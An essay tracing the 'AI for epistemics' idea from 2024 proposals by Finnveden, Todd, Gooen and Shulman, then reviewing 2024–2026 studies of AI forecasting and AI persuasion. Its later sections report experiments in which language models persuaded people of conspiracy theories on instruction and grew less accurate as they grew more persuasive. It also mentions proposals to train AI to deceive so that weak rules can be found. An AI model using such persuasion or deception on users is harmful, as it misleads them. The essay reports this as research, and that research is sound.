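Buterin's essay treated information mainly as something to defend. Five weeks later, on 3 January 2024, Finnveden published a list of projects that focused on what AI could add to human knowledge. It was one of four lists for people who wanted to prepare society for transformative AI, and most of the projects would be worthwhile even if AI systems did exactly what their developers intended. On Forethought's site the list was headed "Epistemics", and Finnveden thanked Shulman for many of its ideas. Several other people wrote about the subject over the next eight months, and it had a name by August.

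Finnveden thought people could become far more confident in an AI system's honesty than they usually are in another person's, although this might first require a lot of progress on alignment. People tend to agree on a question once the evidence is overwhelming, and he also expected cheap AI labour to gather that much evidence on much harder questions.

Finnveden argued against waiting for AI to solve these problems itself, because nobody knows whether it will be able to give good advice about a danger before it can cause that danger. He wanted the advice to come sooner, much as Bostrom had wanted vaccines and sensors to arrive before biological weapons.

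Finnveden shared Kokotajlo's and Barnes's worry about persuasive AI and added two others. One was that people may ask an AI assistant to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and if some of those views are correct, they may never find out. The other was that people could believe almost anything and keep their power if AI systems make all the decisions that matter, whereas groups with badly mistaken beliefs have so far tended to lose influence. He didn't know how important this pressure to hold accurate beliefs had been in the past, but could not rule out that it had mattered a great deal.

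Some of his proposed projects were modelled on trusted institutions. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, publishes its reasoning so that outsiders can check it, and a new organisation could use AI to do the same for many more subjects. A government agency could resemble the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress estimates that don't come from the president's staff. He also suggested AI that could imitate people of different ideologies to show users how each would respond to an argument. Another idea was to make political campaigns' chatbots cite sources and take the same position with every voter.

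### Forecasters and a startup idea

That spring, Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later helped write AI 2027, were debating Open Philanthropy's decision to spend more on forecasting. They continued the debate in March on a podcast, *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?* (Gooen and Lifland, 2024; "EA" is effective altruism). The debate was difficult partly because people meant different things by "forecasting". Lifland thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants did much less good than its AI safety grants, and he was most hopeful about forecasting projects closely tied to AI. Gooen had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, when he and his institute called the wider subject "wisdom and intelligence".

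The name "AI for epistemics" was in the title of a post by Todd (2024) on 20 May. The post, *Project idea*, described a plan he had come across in the San Francisco Bay Area that February. Todd expected people to face many hard judgments because of AI, such as how likely a new system was to be misaligned or how its release would affect the economy. If a century of technological progress took less than five years, they would have to make some of these judgments very quickly. He thought that improving the judgments slightly could be worth a huge amount in almost any future.

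A company could start by selling forecasts to investors, which would bring in money and build its reputation. It could also give political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using it when a major decision about AI came up. Todd also suggested starting with a team inside an AI company, a cheaper rival to the big consultancies, or a nonprofit for policymakers. A team inside an AI company would have access to the best models and the people making decisions, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its independence. He warned that some methods might speed up AI development in general.

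The plan assumes that skill in finance carries over to the decisions Todd cared about. A system that predicts share prices gets thousands of corrections a day, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on whether a new AI model is hiding its aims. The company could therefore build an excellent reputation in finance without learning much about the question the minister has to answer.

### Gooen's epistemic software

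Gooen published a much more detailed plan in June. He used the term "LLM-based epistemic process" for any research procedure in which a large language model (LLM) does most or all of the work. One system might choose the questions, collect data, email an expert with an offer of payment, build a numerical model, make a forecast and present the result. He thought people were wrong to picture AI forecasters replacing humans in tournaments, because a trained AI system doesn't need the scores and prizes that tournaments use to motivate people. It could make forecasts inside ordinary software whenever someone needed one.

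He also proposed a way to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. Researchers could maintain a simple standard system and give it the same questions as any new system, at the same time and with the same data. The gap between their scores would measure the improvement. A standard system could also settle vague questions, such as whether people will generally consider a project a failure in 2026. Forecasters could instead predict the average verdict from 20 runs of a named AI system.

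To limit the danger, Gooen proposed that developers use their own tools to judge whether improving them further would do good, and stop if the answer was no. This safeguard is weak in the most important cases, because a flawed tool may misjudge itself and developers with money at stake may ignore an unwelcome answer. Gooen acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use better forecasts to control their populations, but guessed that the gains elsewhere would outweigh the damage. He thought the most likely failure was that nonprofit projects would have no effect, since the big AI companies might build the same abilities into their models.

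A reader doubted that accurate forecasts would produce good decisions. In his example, the United States has failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast puts the chance of success within a year at 10%. A new ambassador then meets every member of the country's parliament and promises that Washington will owe them a favour if they support the deal in public. A year later the government signs. The forecast may have been reasonable, but it couldn't have provided the ambassador's idea. Gooen replied that language models can generate ideas too, and asked for a task that people would reliably do better. The reader suggested having forecasters judge a mix of options from people and AI to see whose were best. That would test how well each thinks of good options, separately from how well they predict the results.

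### Shulman's honest advisers

*Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), released in July, contains Shulman's fullest account of the idea, which Todd and Finnveden had both thanked him for. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Shulman's main example was COVID-19, which he said had done more than $10 trillion of damage.

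He considered how AI advisers could have helped at each stage of the pandemic. Local officials in China may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI adviser that their superiors trusted could have told them to report it, and following that advice would have protected them from blame. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while its own was faulty. An AI adviser could have warned the president that the delay would hurt his chances of re-election. Governments also spent far too little on producing vaccines early because politicians feared paying for one that didn't work. If everyone had known that a trusted AI system recommended the purchase, refusing would have been riskier.

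Shulman's account addresses a weakness in earlier forecasting projects. Analysts in the US intelligence agencies gained nothing by citing the prediction market. The officials Shulman describes gain protection by following the AI system, but only if the public already trusts it.

The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge. For example, Democrats running against President Trump in 2020 might have asked their own AI advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that many people would be horrified by such a plan if they knew about it, and that voters could use AI to find out who was to blame for a failure. He said the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters switched sides because of such assessments.

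Voters would still need to know which AI system was honest. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this might be critical, since nobody should simply believe ChatGPT if it recommended regulations that suited OpenAI. He wanted computer scientists from rival parties to train their own models to predict events, then examine the models' internal workings to find what each treated as true. If the rival models agreed, people who couldn't check any of them would have good reason to believe the answer, just as people can be reassured when geologists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs. The agreement would be weaker evidence if all the models had learned from the same biased texts.

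Shulman also explained why long-range forecasting is hard to train. An AI system can learn from predictions about a million different workers, because their lives are largely independent. But there was only one 2008 recession, and a model that learns about it from one question also learns something about unemployment and health in the following years. Even if each pair in a set of a million outcomes has a correlation of only 0.01, their average is only about as informative as the average of 100 independent outcomes.

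He proposed getting around the shortage by testing methods of reasoning instead of individual answers. Researchers could write rules for good reasoning, check which ones lead AI systems to the truth on questions with known answers, and then apply those rules to questions whose answers are unknown. One of his examples was *preregistration*, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis and a method before collecting data. He said roughly half of the studies in leading journals fail to replicate, but studies that a journal accepted before the results were known have replicated much more often. Researchers could also reward an AI system for deceiving people while following the rules, to find where the rules were too weak.

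He hoped this would help even with philosophy, where Wei Dai had argued there was no ground truth to train on. As evidence, Shulman pointed to past arguments for the divine right of kings and for keeping women out of the professions, which relied on factual claims and bad reasoning that better scrutiny would have exposed. But rules that work for forecasting might not work for ethics, and researchers couldn't use the same method to check whether they did.

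Shulman was less sure that much of this needed a separate effort. When Wiblin asked what business would build it, Shulman answered that companies would develop many of the same abilities anyway, because an AI system that writes software must predict whether a program will crash. He thought small outside groups had one great advantage over AI companies, their independence, which they could use to test the companies' models for dishonesty and bias.

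### "Unforced errors"

On 23 August, Forethought released Finnveden's essay, the most systematic argument on the subject. He put "AI for epistemics" in quotation marks in the title, as a phrase readers might already know. He attributed most of the risk of AI takeover to "unforced errors" by powerful people who underestimate that risk. His estimate of the probability of takeover "would more than halve" if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He thought most of the risk of extinction came from similar mistakes, because he strongly suspected that powerful people could stop the few who wanted extinction.

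To illustrate the claim with invented numbers, suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, and would be 4% if everyone in power judged the risk well. A project that made this good judgment 5 percentage points more likely would cut the chance of takeover by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 percentage points. That would be an extraordinary achievement for a small team, but far less than half the risk. Finnveden estimated the benefit of good beliefs but gave no figure for how much any project would improve them.

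The estimate also depends on a prediction about how governments would act. Finnveden expected a government that saw a serious risk of takeover to stop its own companies from racing. Races between countries worried him more, because each country might think the gap between winning and losing was as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. He was "decently optimistic" that countries would find a way to stop if all of them put the risk at 20% or more. But two governments could agree about the danger of AI and still misjudge each other's intentions, so tools meant to help them stop racing would also have to help each check that the other was keeping its commitments.

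### Why early choices might last

Finnveden argued that work done now could affect whether people end up with good AI advice, because people with poor methods of reasoning may be unable to recognise better ones and a trustworthy institution needs years to build a track record. He considered these arguments less solid than his case that good AI advice matters.

Finnveden's most distinctive argument concerns a *veil of ignorance*. People usually expect a reliable new method to support what they already believe, so they may endorse it before they know its conclusions. Two rival parties might agree today to give weight to an AI system with a good forecasting record, but if they waited until it had contradicted one of them on immigration, that party would probably refuse. He noted that people who distrust an existing method may be an exception, since they may expect a similar one to disappoint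 them too.

He could also imagine AI companies either working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis or putting almost all their effort into technical research, though he admitted that being able to imagine both might only reflect his own ignorance. He thought any neglect of forecasting and analysis would probably be temporary, because sufficiently capable AI could take up the work later. But a delay of a year or two could be harmful if it came just as people were making decisions about the first transformative systems. He also wanted governments, opposition parties and AI companies to get these tools at about the same time, so that they could check one another.

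### Three goals

Finnveden wanted society to develop good norms for AI that produces original research, the kind of unpublished work Wikipedia would not accept. He thought people should be able to see how an AI system reached a result, and that governments should not suppress results they dislike. He also thought groups with different politics should each have an institution they trust, with enough technical skill to check the methods.

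Finnveden also wanted norms for AI systems that answer people's questions. Companies would publish the rules their systems follow for deciding what to tell users, and independent evaluators would test whether a system contradicted itself with different audiences. Evaluators could also quiz people on a subject after those people had discussed related topics with the system. If they did systematically worse than others, the system might be misleading them even if each of its statements was true. He also suggested banning payments for favourable treatment, so that Walmart could run its own chatbot but could not pay OpenAI to make ChatGPT praise Walmart.

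The remaining goal was to make AI unusually good at finding and conveying the truth, relative to its general ability, and to give people good reason to trust it. Finnveden defined this goal through three contrasts.

An AI system can get better at persuading people of truths while a larger share of the beliefs it creates are false, if it also gets better at persuading them of falsehoods. Suppose a system makes equal numbers of true and false claims. If it convinces 90% of listeners of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the beliefs it creates will be true. If more training raises those figures to 99% and 90%, only about 52% will be true. Finnveden cited a Google DeepMind test in which models seemed much better at convincing people of true things than false ones. He wondered whether this was only because developers had trained them to be honest. Rohin Shah,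 who had debated Wei Dai in 2019 and now worked at DeepMind, said that to his knowledge the researchers had no trouble getting the model to lie.

Finnveden distinguished understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from building new technology, which includes coding, robotics, and AI and biology research. He suspected, without being confident, that advancing understanding faster than technology would be good, because new technology could cause accidents or help terrorists. He thought this was possible because the two kinds of work need different methods. An engineer who can easily test a hundred designs needs only one that works, even if the reasoning behind it was poor, but someone advising on a treaty can't test a hundred treaties and needs reasoning good enough to trust in advance. Building also relies more on precise mathematics, while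 understanding requires people to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias.

This turns Wei Dai's fear that AI would get better at technology faster than at philosophy into a programme of work. The objection is that understanding and building overlap. Gooen saw no clear line between forecasting technology and better general reasoning, and Shulman thought prediction was part of nearly every job. A system that can predict which experiments will succeed would greatly help people build more powerful AI. Finnveden admitted exceptions to every difference on his list. The case for separating understanding from building is strongest in fields like diplomacy, where advances would be of little use to engineers.

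Finnveden favoured research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, so that developers could use that knowledge too. A system trained to predict share prices might develop remarkable theories about the world while its developers saw only the predicted prices. If it had aims of its own, it could use those theories against them. One approach to this, *scalable oversight*, gives human supervisors AI help so that they can judge work they couldn't check alone. Another, *weak-to-strong generalisation*, studies whether a powerful model can learn to do a task well from a weaker supervisor's imperfect feedback. This work was already part of alignment research, which made it the least novel of his proposals and perhaps the easiest to defend.

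### Choosing projects that would last

Finnveden expected many improvements to become worthless within a couple of years. He advised against building anything that others would build better, such as general AI agents. He also cited the *bitter lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that AI methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. A forecasting program made of hand-written steps would therefore not be worth building.

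Finnveden favored a system that would produce forecasting questions automatically. One AI model could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, a second could answer them, and a third could read the newspaper and score the answers. More computing power would mean more training data. There would be less data for forecasts up to a year ahead, but researchers could compare kinds of reasoning and train models to use the kinds that worked best. For longer forecasts, they would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what had worked for forecasts over months. Finnveden wanted some researchers to use AI to mislead people as subtly as possible in these experiments. If people accepted terrible forecasts over months, researchers should assume that a deceptive AI system could also mislead people about the next decade.

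Training a model only on old texts would allow experiments on much longer forecasts, which Finnveden called "past-casting". One difficulty is that an editor may have updated an old news article after the event, giving the answer away. Researchers could also feed a model its training texts in chronological order, so that each new text came from a later period than it had seen, but a company would have to commit to this before an expensive training run. Almost a year later, a reader on LessWrong asked whether anyone had studied how chronological training affects a model's abilities, and nobody in the exchange knew of a direct test. Very long-range past-casting would require training on artificial text, but Finnveden declined to recommend research on this because it might speed up AI in general.

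He made one exception to his rule about lasting work. A demonstration that soon became obsolete could still be useful, because it might persuade AI companies and governments to invest in better advice. He wasn't sure that they would notice. He guessed that human forecasting had never become popular because professionals change their habits slowly and forecasting skill alone doesn't let an outsider beat them. He expected AI to do better, since people already measure its performance with numbers and it would eventually outperform human experts. But greater accuracy doesn't address bureaucracy, which most of the officials interviewed about the US forecasting tools named as the problem.

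On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why these projects should come before tests for deceptive AI or for hacking ability. The essay did not compare them, and its rule of favoring durable and neglected projects doesn't resolve the question, because tests for deception might also be both. In its 2026 paper, Forethought argued that as AI takes over more research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly, and the hard part will eventually be getting people to trust the right ones. That weakens the case for many of the technical projects in the 2024 essay. Finnveden had written less about norms and public trust, but he said this was an accident of how the essay came about and that they were no less important.

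### From what AI states to what it can work out

Finnveden helped write both "Truthful AI" and the 2024 essay, so the change between them partly reflects a shift in his emphasis. The 2021 paper was mainly about rules for what AI systems may state. By 2024, researchers were reporting that language models could forecast nearly as well as human crowds. Finnveden now focused mostly on questions nobody had answered yet, such as whether a particular treaty would hold.

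The 2021 standards remained a smaller part of the plan. In January, Forethought's list included an organisation that would test popular AI models for truthfulness, citing the earlier paper for details. In August, Finnveden said a law against blatant falsehoods could be good if judges applied it fairly and only to clear cases, but very bad if politicians used it to push their own agendas.

Original research by AI also needs a different kind of check. Evaluators can compare a shop's claim about a hat with what scientists know about ultraviolet light, but they can't check a new theory or a forecast for 2040 that way. They have to examine how the system reached its answer, how well it has done on similar questions, and whether rival groups get the same result with their own systems.

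## What experiments showed about AI forecasts and persuasion, 2024–2026

Finnveden's essay relied on the hopes that AI systems could learn to forecast events and that developers could make them better at convincing people of true things than of false ones. When he wrote, evidence on forecasting was only starting to arrive, and there was very little on persuasion. Researchers have since run large experiments on both.

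### How AI caught up with the best forecasters

GPT-4 forecast poorly in a 2023 tournament on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) reports an average Brier score of 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for the human crowd's median forecast. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so it contained almost nothing about the recent events behind the questions.

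In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a system that used news articles to make forecasts. For each question, a language model wrote search queries, and the system fetched articles published before a chosen date. Models then rated the articles for relevance and summarised the best ones. Several copies of GPT-4 read the summaries, wrote reasons for and against, and gave probabilities, which the system averaged. Some copies had extra training on past cases in which the model had beaten the human crowd.

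The researchers tested this system on 914 questions from five forecasting sites. It scored 0.179, where lower is better, compared with 0.149 for the crowds on those sites and 0.208 for GPT-4 alone, the best model without the extra steps. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4 alone closed about 40% of the gap between that score and the crowd's, and the full system closed about 70%. Most of the difference between the full system and GPT-4 alone came from engineering around an existing model.

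*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) put 31 tournament questions to twelve models, without a system for finding news, and took the median answer. The models' median scored 0.20 and the human crowd scored 0.19, a difference that could easily be chance. But with only 31 questions, the gap would have had to be about 0.08 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a real human lead. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast above 50% on questions that resolved "yes" and "no" about equally often. GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved by 17% to 28% after seeing the human median, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

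Halawi and colleagues used questions that had already closed, so their system could have found the answer in an article that was updated later. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoided that risk by scoring models only on questions that were still open when the models answered. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the benchmark. About half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. In the first results, superforecasters clearly outperformed every model.

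In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described their disagreement that October and projected that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026. At the time, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better) and superforecasters scored 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

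AI systems caught up with superforecasters in July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system works much as Halawi's did. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. AI had already matched them in May on the automatically generated questions, where looking up a lot of data helps more.

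By September the benchmark gave superforecasters 68.9 and the best specialised AI 68.8, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. On this scale 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50, which corresponds to

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The superforecasters' 68.9 is therefore a Brier score of about 0.0967, and the best AI's 68.8 is about 0.0973.

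### Doubts about the benchmark

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those given to current systems. To compare the two, the institute has to estimate how hard each set of questions was, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI had caught up with "a snapshot, not a live competitor". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

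Another weakness of the questions from prediction platforms is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the current market price, and copying it is a good strategy. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the data, compared 527 forecasters with the price they had seen. It found that 442 did worse than the price and could not show that any did better. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by making only small changes to the price.

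*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the investment firm Bridgewater's forecasting system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than market prices on a harder set of questions from busy markets. The average of the system's forecasts and those prices was more accurate than the prices alone, so the forecasts evidently contained some information that the traders had missed.

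### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has a cleaner test, because its human professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden from the bots so that nobody can copy them. Metaculus takes the median forecast of ten professionals and of the ten best bots, then compares the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

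100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of 0 is a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won. The last column below converts each season's average into probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the outcome, if the professionals gave it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
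| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for the first four seasons, and then the gap nearly closed. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference of 0.26 points was far too small to be statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the teams were equally good. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the data were consistent with anything from a professional lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2.

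Nine of the ten individual professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The professionals' team won 64% of the spring questions, though the bots often won by larger margins. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, so the choice of bots mattered a lot.

Metaculus also runs simple bots of its own, all with the same instructions. They read a news summary, write down what would happen if nothing changed, describe how the answer could turn out to be yes or no, and then give a probability. One of these bots won the competition in early 2025. None reached the top ten in spring 2026. By then, the leading entrants ran several kinds of research at once. GreeneiBot2, which won that season, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question and had a model read them.

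A better-known result came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans came first and second in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer cup, and AFP (2026) noted in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that no AI had won before. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, compared such contests to exhibition matches.

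De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He changed his mind partly because judgment now seemed less important to him. People often rely on judgment when a full analysis would take too long, and AI can do the analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. He estimated that research an AI system does in half an hour would take him a week.

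### What the scores leave out

The benchmarks mostly measure skill over weeks or months, because longer-range forecasts take years to score. Shulman had pointed out that long-range outcomes are also too few and too interdependent to make good training data. A system that is very good at predicting next month's inflation may therefore not be especially good at predicting how AI will change the economy in ten years.

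Forecasting skill is even harder to measure for rare catastrophes. If the true chance of an engineered pandemic next year is 1 in 1,000, a system that forecasts 1 in 1,000 and one that forecasts 1 in 100 have expected Brier scores that differ by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. In September the scores of the best AI and the superforecasters differed by about 0.0006, more than seven times as much, and even that gap was too small to show which was better. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store would want to know which system was right, but their leaderboard positions would hardly help.

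Forecasting also depends on someone choosing the questions. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes ForecastBench for including questions on chess players' ratings, and a Metaculus series for including podcast rankings. These questions are useful for testing because they have clear answers, but few policymakers need those answers. An important question may be one that nobody has thought to ask, and forecasting contests don't score participants on coming up with questions.

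Decision-makers usually want to compare options. The minister in the first section would need to know how likely a rival company is to halt its training run if the government orders a halt at home, and how likely if it doesn't. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around 2025. Experts there thought AI was improving but still behind the top superforecasters.

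Even a good conditional forecast can mislead for the same reason as a decision market. A government might order a halt only when the danger is already obvious, in which case rivals would be more likely to halt anyway. One remedy is to have AI forecast the outcome under every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but be easy for an AI system. The institute is testing this in *Freeciv*, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it caused, which nobody can do with a real election.

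Supporters of AI for epistemics most want good forecasts of AI progress, but both human and AI forecasters have predicted it badly. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures. One miss proves little, since 5% events sometimes happen, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Errors that all point the same way suggest a flaw in the method, perhaps too much weight on past rates of change.

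Harford also worries that people who receive a finished forecast miss out on the thinking that went into it. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, probably because a good forecast requires an open mind. Officials who only read the forecast don't get that benefit.

However, some people forecast better with AI help. Schoenegger, Tetlock and others gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, and another's was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that would not discuss predictions. Both stronger assistants improved people's accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. After the researchers removed one unusual question, the improvement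 was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. People could evidently benefit from flawed advice, though the study doesn't show whether they would later forecast better without the assistant.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The assistants in that experiment were meant to inform people. Other researchers studied the use of AI to change people's minds, and their first major result was encouraging.

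In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each person described the theory in their own words, gave the evidence they found convincing, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model. The conversations averaged about eight minutes.

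Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, so a person who had been 80% confident would typically end at about 64%. About a quarter of participants dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with about 2% of the control group. The reduction lasted at least two months and appeared even in people who held the theory strongly. Earlier researchers had suspected that such people believe these theories for psychological reasons that evidence can't change. Costello and colleagues thought it more likely that nobody had given them good enough evidence on the particular points that bothered them. The same group and other colleagues have since reported a similar reduction for antisemitic theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

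A professional fact-checker rated a sample of the model's claims as 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The researchers have since posted a correction archive of the data, and they still report a reduction of about 20% in its description.

The result shows that AI can be an effective teacher, but it isn't evidence that AI tends to favour the truth, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue against theories that were almost all false.

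### Political persuasion

In the largest study of AI persuasion on political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. The models made 466,769 claims that could be checked. An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of each one, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

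Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a static 200-word message did, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the person's characteristics, which had worried many people, added less than a percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and giving it better instructions raised the effect by up to 27%.

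The most effective instruction told the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence. To test whether the number of claims explained the effect, the researchers assigned instructions at random and compared the average number of claims under each one with the average change in opinion. Instructions that produced more claims also changed opinions more.

But the more persuasive models were less accurate. One training method used a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the listener most, and sent that one. It increased persuasion by about two points and lowered accuracy by about two. Accuracy fell further when the researchers combined everything that increased persuasion.

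| | Average conversation | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims that could be checked | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

People who spoke to the most persuasive AI setup heard more than three times as many true claims as the average participant, and about seven times as many false ones. Few could have checked 22 claims in a roughly nine-minute conversation.

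The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to use deceptive information made its claims less accurate, but it did not change more minds. The errors look more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly. If so, developers could make persuasive systems more accurate without making them less persuasive. Campaigns have little reason to pay for greater accuracy, though, because voters rarely find out which claims were wrong.

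Experiments around real elections found a similar pattern. In December 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an AI system arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for television and online video advertisements. Effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to start the conversation.

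*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversations. When the researchers limited how much the AI could write, its advantage disappeared. Humans who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the AI was using a method available to anyone, only faster. This evidence is partly correlational, but the experiment with the limit supports the same conclusion. The finding also suggests that capping the length of political chatbots' replies might protect voters more than banning the use of their personal data.

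### Whether people end up better informed

To tell whether a change of opinion is an improvement, researchers have to measure whether people's beliefs are closer to the truth afterwards. In September 2025 Lennart Luettgau and others, including Hackenburg, reported on experiments with 2,858 people who researched political issues either by talking to an AI system or by searching the web. Both methods were equally effective at increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones, and this held for different models and even when the researchers varied the instructions. In a survey for the same paper, about 13% of eligible British voters said they had used AI in the week before the 2024 election to look for information relevant to their vote.

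That result is reassuring about ordinary use, in which a person asks questions and the system tries to answer them. But someone who wants to mislead the public would not let the system answer honestly. AI also did no better than a method people already had.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and several colleagues, reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory with some people and for it with others. A version without its safety restrictions raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. People also preferred the model that promoted the theory, and trusted AI more after talking to it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave very similar results, so OpenAI's restrictions had done little to stop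 it from promoting conspiracy theories.

Two other findings were more hopeful. A second conversation, in which AI corrected the false claims, reversed the new beliefs. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A model that must be accurate can still present facts selectively, but it has far fewer to use when the conclusion is false.

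### What this means for Finnveden's hope

Finnveden had wondered whether models in the Google DeepMind test were better at convincing people of true things only because developers had trained them to be honest. The 2026 experiments support that suspicion. GPT-4o had no built-in advantage when arguing for the truth but gained one when instructed to be accurate. In Finnveden's terms, training a model to persuade will make it more convincing about both true and false claims, and the share of true beliefs it creates may fall.

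An accuracy rule makes it much harder for a model to convince people that a government staged an attack, because the evidence is against that claim. The rule protects people less on taxes or immigration, where a model can argue strongly for either side using only true statements. On those topics, people would need something closer to Finnveden's proposal of quizzing them afterwards on the whole subject.

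Forecasting looks more promising than persuasion because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Training a system on outcomes rewards it for being right, whereas training it to change people's minds rewards it for being believed. In about three years, training on outcomes has taken AI from barely better than guessing to roughly the level of the best human forecasters. But this training works only where outcomes arrive soon enough to learn from, and people still need a conversation or a written explanation to understand a forecast. The system that explains it could have been trained either way, and a listener would find it hard to tell which.

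## AI tools for existential security, 2025–2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of reasoning steps before it answers. In March 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse noted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, that the best models outscored experts with doctorates on difficult science questions. Two years earlier, models had done little better than chance on them.

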